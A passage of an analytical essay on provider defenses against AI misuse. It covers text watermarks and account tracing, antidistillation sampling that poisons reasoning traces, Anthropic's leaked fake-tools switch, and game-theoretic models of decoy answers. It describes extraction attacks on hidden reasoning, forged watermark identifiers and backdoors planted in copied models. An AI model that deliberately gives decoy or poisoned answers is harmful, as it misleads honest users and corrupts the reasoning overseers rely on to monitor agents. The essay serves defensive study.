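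The calculation also assumes that each token is separate evidence, but repeated phrases break this assumption. If "Obama" is green after "Barack" under one user's key, it is green every time the phrase occurs, so a long article about Barack Obama could match that user's key by accident. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated phrase only once.

Finally, the *z* formula only approximates the true distribution. The approximation is good for 310 tokens with γ = 0.5, but can be badly wrong for short texts. One example in the original paper has 36 tokens, of which 28 are green, when 9 would be expected in unmarked text. The paper gives the probability of this happening by chance as 6 × 10⁻¹⁴, but an exact binomial calculation gives about 5 × 10⁻¹¹, nearly 1,000 times higher. In the experiments of *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language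 Models* (2023), the test's real false-positive rate was consistently above the theoretical one. Nobody could confirm a rate of one in a trillion by experiment, since that would take trillions of unmarked texts.

Paraphrasing weakens the evidence quickly. A replaced word is green only by chance, and it changes the green list for the next word. If rewording destroys the mark at half of the positions, the share of green tokens falls from 70% to 60%, and the length needed rises fourfold to about 1,240 tokens.

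Rewording can therefore protect a user's identity while leaving the watermark easy to detect. Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider a text of 1,000 tokens, all green, in which an attacker who knows the lists changes 200 tokens to weaken the watermark as much as possible. The altered text still has a *z* of about 6.3, which is overwhelming evidence that the model wrote it but not enough to single out one account in a billion.

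### SynthID-Text and marks for individual users

Google uses a different watermark, SynthID-Text, in its Gemini chatbot. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes how it chooses each token by a tournament. In a simple version, the system draws eight candidates according to the model's own probabilities and pairs them at random. A secret function gives each candidate a score of 0 or 1, and the higher score wins the pair. The four winners go into a second round with a new function, and the winner of the third round becomes the next token. Marked text therefore scores higher on these functions than ordinary text. Averaged over the random scores, each token is as likely to be chosen as it would be without the watermark.

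Google compared user feedback on nearly 20 million live Gemini responses and found that the watermark did not reduce their quality. Google can apply the watermark without suspecting any particular user, and detecting it shows that Gemini wrote the text but not who asked for it. Like the green-list method, it works best on long texts where the model has many possible wordings. Dathathri and colleagues warn that more advanced models tend to have fewer likely next words, which leaves less room for a watermark.

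Newer research also tries to identify the user. Testing every account's key is slow, and tracing time in the scheme from *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) still grows in proportion to the number of users. Many designs therefore write an account number into the pattern, which takes 30 bits for a billion accounts.

*StealthInk* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) embeds a user ID, a timestamp and a model ID without changing the overall distribution of the text. *SAEMark* (2025) generates several candidates for each sentence and keeps the one that best fits the user's mark, which works without changing the model but takes more computation. *WorldCup Sampling for Multi-bit LLM Watermarking* (2026) adapts the tournament method to carry an identifier. Researchers have mostly tested such methods on texts of about 200 tokens. *Look It Up* (2026) points out that product reviews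 and social media posts are often shorter, so marking them reliably remains an open problem.

Tracing can look very accurate when there are few accounts to choose from. *Watermarking Should Be Treated as a Monitoring Primitive* (Aremu, Zhang and Lukas, 2026) tested nine text watermarks and three image watermarks on up to 16 accounts, each with its own key. Every method traced at least 96% of outputs to the right account, with a false-positive rate of 1% for each key. At that rate, a text would match about ten million wrong accounts out of a billion.

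A single misread bit turns an account number hidden in the text into another number. In *Pin It on Anyone*, Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda (2026) used an existing method to embed 16-bit numbers, enough for 65,536 accounts. The decoder read only 93.5% to 95.8% of the bits correctly, depending on the model, even in unaltered text. Real systems could add error correction, but that takes up more of the text.

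Someone can also change the number deliberately. Batorski and colleagues showed that an attacker without the secret key can sometimes make a text appear to come from an innocent user's account. They warn against treating a decoded identifier as conclusive evidence.

### Tags and decoys compared

A tag is usually much safer than a decoy for an innocent person, unless the tag is an invented detail. A watermark, for example, doesn't change the advice given to a parent who asks about a swallowed cleaning product.

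The attacker also gets a true answer, so a tag can't replace a refusal when the content is dangerous. Tags are better suited to scams, fake reviews and leaked documents, because other people see them. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) describes how some watermarks leave a detectable trace in a model trained on the marked text.

Unlike decoys, tags make surveillance easier. Providers already log who requested what, but Aremu and colleagues point out that those logs stay with the provider, while a watermark travels with the text. If a government agency obtains the keys and the list of accounts for one investigation, it can keep identifying who wrote anonymous posts long afterward without asking the provider again, unless the keys change.

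Outsiders may be able to trace watermarked text to an account without the keys. Aremu and colleagues trained a classifier on up to 4,000 watermarked texts from each of 16 accounts. It identified the source of new texts 73% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing. When all the accounts shared a key, or the texts had no watermark, it did little better than chance. Few people publish thousands of chatbot texts under their own name, but a company might. The experiment covered only one text watermark.

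Aremu and colleagues suggest that a provider could reduce the risk by giving whole groups of users the same key, changing keys regularly or restricting who can use the detector, but they haven't tested these measures. *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (2026) instead proposes a watermark that limits how much any one text can reveal. It allows an accurate estimate of how many texts in a large collection came from a model, but doesn't trace each one. According to the paper, very precise tracking also encourages people to edit their texts to avoid it.

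Giving personal marks only to flagged users would put fewer people under surveillance, but if attackers are rare, most of them would still be innocent. Marking everyone avoids the need to decide whom to suspect, but it makes every user traceable. A mark linked to an account may also create duties under data-protection law.

Even a perfectly accurate tag identifies only the account that received a text, which may not belong to the person who misused it. Suppose a company trainer asks a chatbot for a realistic investment scam letter to use in a course on fraud, and someone on the course sends it to real victims. The watermark would identify the trainer's account. *Majority Bit-Aware Watermarking For Large Language Models* (2025) advises against using a watermark as the only evidence when the stakes are high. The provider's logs would not clear the trainer either, because they would show that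 the trainer asked for the letter but not who sent it.

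## False outputs against the copying of models

A hidden mark may show afterwards that someone reused a text, but by then a rival who wanted to copy the model has already done so. Some researchers have therefore looked for ways to make the copied text harmful to whoever trains a model on it.

### Why copying invites deception

In distillation, researchers call the provider's model the *teacher* and the copier's model the *student*. The most valuable part of a reply is often the *reasoning trace*, the steps a model writes out before its answer.

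Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese AI companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax) collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is roughly 700 exchanges per account, a number an ordinary developer could easily reach. Later campaigns were larger, including one of 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026).

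Deciding which of these requests to refuse is hard. Anthropic cites a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Such a prompt becomes suspicious only when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

Deception looks more promising against copying than against jailbreaks, because a copier collects too many replies to read. *DistillGuard* (2026), which tests defenses against distillation, defines a "naive attacker" who sends each prompt once, keeps the reply word for word and trains on everything without filtering. False replies could ruin a copier's training run, whereas a decoy might waste only a few minutes of a jailbreaker's time. The damage would happen during training, after the copier has paid for the data, and its cause may be hard to find.

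More careful copiers can ask the same question several times and combine the replies, or discard any that fail a check. A program can check most answers in mathematics and programming, so these copiers would soon discard plainly false ones. Anthropic reports that coding was among the skills these companies wanted most.

People other than the copier may also read the false outputs. Anthropic found one reseller that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with requests from unrelated customers. According to ClawBeat, some labs silently rerouted their own customers' requests to Claude. If Anthropic had answered those accounts with decoys, someone asking another company's chatbot about a medicine could have received a false answer.

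### Wrong labels and planted weaknesses

This kind of defense is older than commercial chatbots. In 2020 Kariyappa and Qureshi proposed "adaptive misinformation" to protect image classifiers, which identify what a picture shows. Someone trying to copy a classifier without its training pictures has to query it with other pictures, and the classifier is usually less confident about pictures unlike those it was trained on. The system returns the normal prediction when the classifier's confidence is high, but mixes in predictions from a second network, trained to be wrong, when confidence falls below a threshold. This reduced the accuracy of copied models by up to 40%, while reducing accuracy for honest users by less than 0.5%.

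Those numbers depend on honest users sending the kind of picture the classifier was built for. A chatbot's honest users ask about a much wider range of subjects, including rare diseases and obscure programming languages, and a distiller's prompts can be quite ordinary. An unfamiliar prompt is therefore a poor reason to suspect a user of copying the model.

*HoneypotNet* (2025), which also protects image classifiers, tries to plant a weakness in the copy. It replaces the classifier's last layer with one that alters the reported probabilities but mostly preserves accuracy. The designers tune this layer against a simulated copier so that a model trained on the probabilities acquires a *backdoor*, which makes it misclassify a picture when a particular pattern is added. The classifier's owner can use the pattern to show that a model is a copy or to make the copy fail. But everyone who used the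 copy would also be exposed to the backdoor, including customers who didn't know where the model came from.

A watermark can provide evidence of copying without harming the copier's model or giving honest users false answers. A model trained on watermarked text can pick up a faint preference for the words that the watermark favors. In the experiments of *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, this preference was detectable when only 5% of the training text was watermarked, with evidence so strong that it would arise by chance less than once in 100,000 tests.

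The provider still has to find the copy and test it, which it can do only after the rival has trained the model. A rival who reworded all the text before training on it would weaken the mark. A developer might also inherit the mark innocently from chatbot text that other people had posted online, so finding it would not by itself prove deliberate copying.

### How antidistillation sampling works

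*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known attempt to spoil a language model's output for training a student model. The method is designed to keep replies useful to readers.

Antidistillation sampling makes some tokens more likely, as a green-list watermark does, but it favors tokens when training on them would harm a student model. The provider doesn't know which model the copier is training, so it uses a small model of its own, the *proxy*, as a stand-in.

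Let θ be the proxy's weights, and let ℓ(θ) be its error on a set of test problems. One step of training on a token *x* changes the weights to

θ⁺ = θ + η∇log *p*(*x* | θ)

where *p*(*x* | θ) is the probability that the proxy gives to *x* in that context, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights, and η is the size of the step. The harm done by training on *x* is then

Δ(*x*) = ℓ(θ⁺) − ℓ(θ)

If this is positive, the proxy has become worse at the problems. The teacher now chooses each token with a probability proportional to

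exp[log *p*ₜ(*x*)/τ + λΔ(*x*)]

Here *p*ₜ(*x*) is the teacher's own probability for *x*, and τ is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. λ sets the strength of the poison, and at λ = 0 the teacher writes normally. Suppose τ is 1 and two candidates have probabilities of 60% and 40%. If λΔ is 0 for the first and 1 for the second, the second candidate's probability rises to 64%.

Calculating Δ directly would be hopelessly slow, since it would take a trial training step and a full set of test problems for every token in the vocabulary. Savani and colleagues found a shortcut. They calculate *g* = ∇ℓ(θ) once, which is the direction in which a change of weights increases the proxy's error fastest. They then keep a second copy of the proxy, moved a tiny distance ε in that direction, and estimate the harm as

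Δ̂(*x*) = [log *p*(*x* | θ + ε*g*) − log *p*(*x* | θ)] / ε

A token scores above zero if the worsened proxy assigns it a higher probability than the original does, and training on such tokens pulls a student toward the worsened version. The shortcut works because, for a small training step, Δ/η is approximately the inner product of ∇ℓ(θ) and ∇log *p*(*x* | θ). This product is also the rate at which log *p*(*x*) changes as the weights move along *g*, which the comparison of the two proxies measures. The constant η can be absorbed into λ. The shortcut needs only two extra passes through a small model for each new token.

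Savani and colleagues used a teacher with 7 billion parameters, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model as the proxy, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as the student. The poisoned traces were tuned against the proxy, so they had to work on a student from a different model family. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the teacher still answered 70% correctly, while its traces left the student worse than if it had never trained on them. Raising the temperature alone could also spoil the traces, but matching this effect reduced the teacher's accuracy to 20%.

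False outputs make the model less accurate for honest users. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) reports that when the teacher keeps at least 70% accuracy, a 20% drop in the teacher's accuracy comes with a drop of about 40% in the student's. Few customers would accept a model that much less accurate.

The sample traces show roughly what users would see. At a setting where the teacher scored 82%, it correctly works out how much more money a girl called Betty needs for a wallet, but inserts a stray "1000 minus 95" along the way and calls her "Stingy Betty" at the end. At 71%, it begins a problem about a painter's sales by repeating the word "fiber" and apologizing that it is only meant to provide "XML-RPC requests", then solves the problem correctly. At 28%, most of the trace is gibberish in several languages. At the 71% setting and below, both a paying customer and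 a copier who glanced at a sample would notice something odd.

A provider could limit the loss of accuracy for legitimate users by poisoning only the replies to flagged accounts. Everyone else would still get unaltered answers, but a wrongly flagged user would unknowingly receive poisoned ones.

### Whether the damage lasts

Savani and colleagues tested their student models immediately after distillation. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues point out in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that a real copier would probably keep training. Developers commonly follow distillation with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems many times and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

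Javaheri and colleagues repeated the antidistillation experiment with smaller models and three strengths of poison, which lowered the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% relative to normal. Right after distillation, the poisoned students did worse than one trained on clean traces. After reinforcement learning, the students given the two weaker doses had almost caught up, and they did better than a student trained with reinforcement learning alone, so the copier still gained from the poisoned data. Only the strongest dose did lasting damage, which Javaheri and colleagues attributed to the teacher being very bad. They thought even the 10% loss would probably be too much for a commercial product.

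In their explanation, distillation increases the number of problems that the student can solve at least once in many attempts, even if its first attempt often fails. Reinforcement learning then makes the successful attempts more frequent. It seems that a student can still learn approaches from poisoned traces that it would not have found by itself, and that the later training removes the bad habits it picked up with them.

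The same study casts doubt on a more honest defense, showing users only a summary of the model's reasoning. Javaheri and colleagues gave the summaries and final answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini to a weak model, had it reconstruct the missing steps, and trained a student model on the reconstructions. After reinforcement learning, this student did about as well as one trained on the full hidden traces, which they had extracted by another attack. The experiments covered only mathematics and students of at most 3 billion parameters.

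A copier can also recover some of the loss by choosing its data more carefully. Allouah, Koyejo and Haghifam (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, treat the problem as a contest between a teacher that must stay useful and a student that adapts. Students that gave more weight to the most valuable examples recovered substantially more ability than the usual tests suggest. Against these students, defenses that require a lot of computation lost much of their apparent advantage over PoE, a defense that requires much less. They conclude that strong distillation remains difficult to stop.

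Some newer defenses change how a reasoning trace is written. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) mixes styles within the teacher's traces, and students trained on them do worse on GSM8K. Paraphrasing the traces with DIPPER, a program from 2023, did not undo the effect, so the defense is more robust than one that depends on particular words. However, a copier today would more likely have a general language model rewrite every trace in one plain style, which is a much harder test.

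Javaheri and colleagues doubt that any change to individual replies can prevent copying in general. A mathematician who asks for a proof needs the same steps as a copier who wants to train a model to prove theorems, so removing steps hurts both. They think detecting groups of related queries is more promising. But they also mention that Claude Fable 5's refusal to answer cybersecurity questions reportedly kept a rival from copying its skills in that area.

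### The fake tools in Claude Code

At least one company has written software to deceive people who try to copy its models. Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, runs on the user's computer and sends requests to a model on Anthropic's servers. On March 31, 2026, people noticed that Anthropic had accidentally published Claude Code's full source code in an update. The developer alex000kim read the code that morning and described a switch called ANTI_DISTILLATION_CC.

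When the switch is on, Claude Code adds a field to its requests with the value "fake_tools". Four conditions have to hold:

- Anthropic built this version of the program with the switch enabled.
- The user started it from the command line.
- The requests go directly to Anthropic and not through another company's cloud.
- A setting that Anthropic controls remotely is also on.

The leaked code shows that much, but the rest of the usual account concerns the server, whose code did not leak. alex000kim writes that the field tells the server to add decoy tool definitions to the model's hidden instructions. A tool definition describes something the model can use, such as a command for reading a file. The decoys are presumably meant to contaminate the data of anyone who records Claude Code's traffic to train a rival model. This is a reasonable reading of the names, but it doesn't establish what the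 fake tools were, whether the server ever added them, or whether they affected a copied model.

It is also unclear how the contamination would work. If the server adds the definitions after the request arrives, someone recording traffic on the user's side never sees them. The recording would be contaminated only if the fake tools appeared in Claude's replies, for example because Claude tried to call one. A student model trained on those replies might call tools that don't exist, which would make it less reliable and might also reveal the source of its training data. But honest users would get the same useless calls in their own sessions.

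The conditions in the code don't check whether the user behaves like someone trying to copy the model. Anthropic could have used the remote setting to turn on the fake tools either for suspicious accounts or for a random sample of customers.

Commentators disagree about whether the switch was ever on. *Security Deep Dive*, an unsigned analysis, says the defenses are off in the published code because the function that reads such switches always returns "false". It infers that the defenses worked only in Anthropic's internal versions. However, that function is in a folder for stubs, which are placeholders for missing code, so it can't show how Anthropic set the switch in the version that customers installed.

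The defense was easy to bypass once people knew about it. A copier could delete the field from each request before it reached Anthropic, turn off experimental features with a single setting, or connect to the model without the command-line program. alex000kim estimated that anyone serious about copying Claude Code would find these workarounds after reading the source code for about an hour.

The code also contains a mechanism by which the server could replace what Claude writes between tool calls with a summary. The server could attach a signature to the summary and later use it to restore the original text. This hides material from anyone copying the model, but it doesn't add anything false. According to alex000kim, the mechanism applied only to Anthropic's own employees.

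### What Anthropic and OpenAI say they do

Five weeks before the leak, Anthropic announced that it was developing safeguards to "reduce the efficacy of model outputs for illicit distillation" without making Claude worse for legitimate customers. That could mean poisoning the outputs or merely shortening them. The companies' later announcements are more specific.

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gave early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data distillers harvest by around 90% to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognizes, so the true reduction may be smaller.

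*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, describes the measures in detail. Anthropic's newest API customers can no longer edit the earlier part of a conversation, a method copiers had used to extract hidden reasoning. Older Claude models can't read the reasoning of newer ones. A two-stage classifier blocks attempts to extract reasoning, such as a request to translate it into another language, and blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. Accounts that keep trying get stricter usage limits, and Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of them, some within two hours of their first attack.

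OpenAI's announcements followed a campaign that began in July. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* says the operators manipulated its models into reproducing protected reasoning, without breaking its encryption. They moved encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and had a model write it out, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a Japanese news report. On July 24 and 25, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 such requests. That averages fewer than four per user, so a rule triggered only by repeated offenses from one account would have missed many of them.

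OpenAI has since trained its models to recognize and refuse these requests, and added classifiers that inspect the prompt and the reply. The classifiers also check what a model sends to outside tools, in case a copier has told it to hide its reasoning there. If someone edits an earlier message, the API discards the reasoning that came after it. OpenAI also looks for links between accounts and acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts each week.

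To test the changes, OpenAI had six models attack its own models and adapt their attacks to the responses. The share of attacks that obtained reasoning from an earlier question fell from 54.0% on GPT-6 Astra, with its original safeguards, to 0.2% on GPT-6.2 Astra. The share that obtained reasoning about the current question fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. These figures don't cover copiers who train on the final answers, which every customer still receives.

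| Measure | What a copier gets | Possible cost to an honest user |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of reasoning | Less detail | Harder to see why an agent is going wrong |
| Limits on edited conversations | No reasoning from after the edit, or no way to edit | Software needs changes; on OpenAI's API, editing can make answers slower, dearer and worse |
| Classifiers | A refusal or a block | An occasional harmless request fails |
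| Limits and bans | Less access, or none | Loss of service if the company is wrong |

Every measure in the table withholds, blocks or bans. Neither news account mentions decoys, poisoned traces or fake tools, and the introduction to OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* summarizes the company's approach as model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. OpenAI comes closest to silent degradation when it discards reasoning after an edit, because the model must then reason again and may give a worse answer. But OpenAI documents this and tells developers how to avoid it. A company using decoys would have good reason not to announce them publicly, so their absence from these sources is only weak evidence that nobody uses them.

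Experiments by Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that withholding a model's full reasoning makes the model harder to copy. Anthropic trained one student model on full reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries of it. The first scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, and the second scored 71.8%. OpenAI made the same comparison on cybersecurity tasks, adding a little reinforcement learning afterward. With the largest allowance for reasoning, the student trained on full reasoning scored 36.0% on one test of hacking skills and 38.4% on another, compared with 26.2% and 30.6% for the student trained on summaries.

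These results seem to contradict Javaheri and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning erased the difference. One likely reason is that their copier first expanded the summaries into full reasoning, whereas OpenAI's student learned from the summaries directly. The tasks and models also differed. OpenAI's results were also mixed. With a small allowance, the student trained on summaries did better on the first test, by 18.0% to 13.6%. Withholding full reasoning probably makes copying harder, but a determined copier can make up some of the loss.

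Hiding the reasoning is also unpopular with some customers. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that users pay for the hidden reasoning and need it to notice when an autonomous agent has stopped following orders. A summary may leave out the first sign of trouble. Poisoned reasoning would be worse for monitoring, because a supervisor could not tell whether the agent was confused or the trace had been deliberately corrupted.

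Turning distillers away instead of deceiving them also costs a provider revenue. Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by turning away distillers, whose requests amounted to trillions of tokens. A provider that sent them poisoned answers could keep charging them.

Since September 24, 2026, Anthropic has charged customers for requests that a safeguard blocks if the safeguard's false-positive rate is below 0.1%. Anthropic could still wrongly block and bill for up to 1,000 of every million legitimate requests. 日本時事新聞 points out that OpenAI's announcement gives no false-positive rate. Developers billed for a blocked request can at least see the failure and complain, but if they had paid for a poisoned answer, they would probably blame the model or their own code.

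## What attackers do once they expect decoys

A customer who receives a poisoned answer blames the model only while they don't know that the provider might be deceiving them. An attacker who knows the provider may use decoys can treat every answer as a possible fake, and the provider has to plan for that. Game theory studies such situations, where each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

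### Signaling games

In a signaling game, a sender knows something that a receiver doesn't, such as whether a computer is real or a honeypot. The sender gives the receiver a message, which may be false, and the receiver uses it to revise their belief before acting. Carroll and Grosu applied this idea to computer networks in *A game theoretic investigation of deception in network security*. Their defender can disguise a honeypot as a normal computer or a normal computer as a honeypot, and the attacker sees only the disguise.

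Carroll and Grosu looked for equilibria, in which neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy. In a separating equilibrium, real computers and honeypots send different messages, so the attacker can tell them apart. In a pooling equilibrium, they send the same message, and the attacker learns nothing from it. In a hybrid equilibrium, the attacker learns part of the truth from the message. Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2017) explain in *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* that Carroll and Grosu's game has no separating equilibrium, because the defender never wants the attacker to know which machine is which. Çeker and colleagues later added a cost for disguising machines, and in their version the defender sometimes does better by labeling them honestly.

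A provider that sends decoy answers wants them to look like real ones, which is called pooling in signaling games. If they do, the attacker has little except the share of answers that are decoys to help judge whether an answer is real. *Deception by Design* (2015) treats the share of honeypots in a network as fixed, while *Optimal Honeypot Ratio and Convergent Fictitious-Play Learning in Signaling Games* (2025) calculates the best share for the network as a whole. A chatbot provider has less freedom to choose the share, because how many of the answers attackers receive are decoys depends mostly on how well the provider's detector works.

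Real decoys also tend to show signs that they are fake. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) models a sender who may lie and a receiver whose detector catches some lies and occasionally raises a false alarm. Detectors built to catch more lies encouraged the sender to be honest more than detectors built to avoid false alarms did. An accurate detector sometimes benefited the deceptive sender as well as the receiver, so a decoy can be worth using even if attackers can sometimes detect it.

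In these honeypot games, everyone who receives the defender's message is an attacker. The games leave out honest users, who receive most of a chatbot's answers and matter most to its provider.

### What an expected decoy costs the attacker

A simple model shows how much an attacker loses by expecting decoys. Suppose an apparent answer is a decoy with probability *q*. A real answer is worth *G* to the attacker, acting on a false one costs *L*, and checking an answer first costs *c*. An attacker who acts without checking can expect

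(1 − *q*)*G* − *qL*

An attacker who checks, and then acts only on real answers, can expect

(1 − *q*)*G* − *c*

Checking is therefore better when *qL* > *c*. With *q* = 0.3, *G* = 100, *L* = 50 and *c* = 5, acting unchecked is worth 55 and checking first is worth 65.

Without decoys, the attacker would have received 100. If the provider had simply refused in the same 30% of cases, the attacker would have received 70, so most of the loss comes from withholding real answers rather than from deception. Compared with refusals, decoys take another 15 from an attacker who believes everything but only 5 from one who checks. Once an attacker expects decoys, what they add to refusals is therefore mainly the work of checking.

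The table shows how the attacker's payoff changes with the share of decoys and the cost of a check.

| Share of decoys | Refusals instead of decoys | Act unchecked | Check first, at a cost of 5 | Check first, at a cost of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 | 95 | 60 |
| 30% | 70 | 55 | 65 | 30 |
| 60% | 40 | 10 | 35 | 0 |
| 90% | 10 | −35 | 5 | −30 |

If answers are easy to check, the attack is still worthwhile even when nine in ten are decoys. If checking is hard, the attacker does better at first to act on answers without checking them, and gives up once more than two thirds are decoys.

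An attacker who checks many answers to find the real ones spends an average of *c*/(1 − *q*) per real answer, where *c* is the cost of one check and *q* is the fraction of answers that are decoys. If *c* is 5, this is about 7 when 30% of the answers are decoys and 100 when 95% are. Against such an attacker, decoys therefore help most when detection is good and real answers are rare, whereas they help most against a trusting attacker when detection is mediocre.

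The model also assumes that checks are always right. In the experiment by Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, checks missed 14% of decoys and rejected 25% of real answers. At those error rates, checking first would be worth only about 45 in the original example, less than the 55 from acting without checking. The attacker would avoid most of the decoys but also reject a quarter of the real answers.

Rowe, Custy and Duong (2007) made a similar calculation for network intruders in *Defending Cyberspace with Fake Honeypots*. They assumed half of all machines were honeypots and breaking into a machine took 30 minutes. A perfect test for honeypots was worth running if it took less than about four and a half minutes, and they thought existing tests were fast enough.

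### When checking is cheap and when it is expensive

An attacker can usually check software easily by running it. A fake login fails at the first attempt, although the attempt may set off an alarm. Many facts are also easy to check against a textbook or another model's answer.

An attacker can also check the source instead of the answer, by asking something they already know. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) simulated this tactic in *Playing Along*. An attacking model tries to find out which team a person works in, and a defending model tries to send it away with a false answer. In about two thirds of the test scenarios, the attacker already knows part of the truth, such as the person's division, and the defender isn't told what the attacker knows. The attacker keeps a trust score for the defender, lowers the score after a contradiction, and leaves when the score reaches zero.

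A defender that simply gave wrong answers fooled 37.3% of the attackers overall but only 4.2% of those with prior knowledge, so it must have fooled nearly all of those without it. When Xiao and colleagues instructed Gemini 3 Pro to reason about the attacker's beliefs, it fooled 34.4% of the attackers with prior knowledge. This fell to 20.8% when the attackers had hints about the defender's tactics and pretended to know things they didn't.

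Training helped. A much smaller model, trained both to fool the attacker and to estimate what the attacker already knew, fooled 42.4% of the informed attackers in the original test. It learned to ask questions that revealed the attacker's knowledge before lying. But a chatbot using this method would need a longer conversation with a suspected user, and Xiao and colleagues assumed that the user was always an attacker.

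Laboratory procedures are at the other extreme. Someone may need weeks, materials and skill to discover that a procedure doesn't work, and even then may blame their own technique. In the model this makes both *c* and *L* large, which helps the defender. But a decoy has this effect only if an expert doesn't spot it on first reading.

A defender can sometimes make checks take longer on purpose. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this to AI agents that search software for security holes, in *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify*. An agent that spends time on a fake hole has less time for real ones. Across 300 searches, agents took 11.1 times as long to verify a suspected hole as to form the suspicion. On average, an agent formed 32 suspicions per search and began to check 24 of them, but it abandoned most of those checks.

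Their system, RedHerring, adds code that looks like a known type of security hole but is harmless, because the program can never reach the dangerous part. One version depends on a problem in number theory. The defender multiplies two large secret primes to get *N*, then picks a number *A* for which the equation

*x*² ≡ *A* (mod *N*)

has no solution. In other words, no square number leaves the same remainder as *A* when divided by *N*. The dangerous code runs only if someone enters a solution, so it never runs. The defender can confirm this quickly with the two primes. Without them, an attacker who knows only *N* and *A* faces a problem that is infeasible to solve when the primes are large enough.

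Zhang and colleagues put five such decoys into each of 70 test versions of open-source programs and gave agents up to three hours to search each one. The decoys reduced the number of real holes found by 38.7% to 60.4%, depending on the model. The researchers then warned the model with the largest drop that the code might contain decoys. It spent less effort on them but still found 37.2% fewer real holes than it did when given the same warning about code without decoys.

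That is the best evidence that decoys can work even when an attacker suspects them, but the agent was warned only that decoys might exist, not how to recognize them. RedHerring also added 13.8% more source code, which honest developers would have to maintain, and it would waste the time of volunteers who look for vulnerabilities to report. A chatbot's false answer rarely comes with a comparable guarantee that it is harmless and hard to disprove.

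Decoys can also fail because the attacker never interacts with them. In *Optional Traps* (2026), a small AI model attacked a practice web service that had decoys alongside a real leaked key. In both sessions with decoys, the model ignored them all and reached its goal in six requests. Two sessions show only that this can happen, but the designers responded by replacing the leaked key with bait. A decoy answer already works this way because it replaces what the attacker asked for.

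### The same doubt for honest users

Honest users have less reason to check answers. The locked-out account owner doesn't expect to be suspected, and has no more reason to doubt the chatbot's instructions than those on the service's help page. In the earlier example of a million conversations, the detector wrongly flagged about 0.5% of the harmless ones. If the provider sent decoys to everyone flagged, *q* would be about 0.005 for an honest user. With *L* = 50, the expected loss from acting on an unchecked answer would be only 0.25, much less than the 5 lost by checking it.

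That decision is sensible for each user, but the losses add up. About 5,000 honest users would act on a decoy and lose 50 each, or 250,000 in total, beyond what they would have lost from refusals. If the 100 attackers expected decoys and checked every answer, they would lose 500 in total. These units are arbitrary, and the comparison leaves out attackers whom a decoy persuades to stop trying. But refusals would have withheld the same dangerous content without the extra harm.

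The loss also varies from person to person. If a parent's question about poison has an *L* of 10,000, even a risk of one in 200 gives an expected loss of 50, so the parent ought to check. But they would have to know that the provider sends decoys and that their question might look suspicious, and they may not have time to check.

If users came to believe that decoys were common, many would start to check every answer. With *L* = 50 and *c* = 5, that happens when they think more than 10% of answers are false. If a million users each checked one answer, they would spend 5 million units in total, far more than the decoys themselves had cost.

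### Traps that attackers learned to avoid

Researchers who defend image classifiers have already faced attackers who expect decoys. An attacker can make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (Shan et al., 2019) proposed training the classifier with deliberate weaknesses, called trapdoors. An attacker searching for a small change would tend to find a trapdoor, because it was the easiest weakness to exploit. Pictures that used a trapdoor produced a pattern inside the classifier that the defender could detect.

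The defense detected earlier attacks with almost perfect accuracy. Shan and colleagues gave an early version to Nicholas Carlini, who broke it about two and a half hours after first reading the code. Carlini (2020) reports in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* that the detector caught none of his attacks, even at a setting where it wrongly flagged 10% of normal pictures. Keeping the pattern secret didn't prevent this. A trapdoor has to attract ordinary attacks to work, so an attacker can learn the pattern from their own attempts.

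Shan and colleagues added randomness and further layers to the defense before they published the final version of their paper, where they acknowledged that attacks designed for trapdoors weaken the defense. Carlini did not test those changes. The following year, *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) described another successful attack, this one on a version with some randomness, and the defense's designers confirmed the result. Carlini's attack required access to the classifier itself, which a chatbot's customers don't have. But attackers can still learn to recognize a secret trap if it responds to every attempt.

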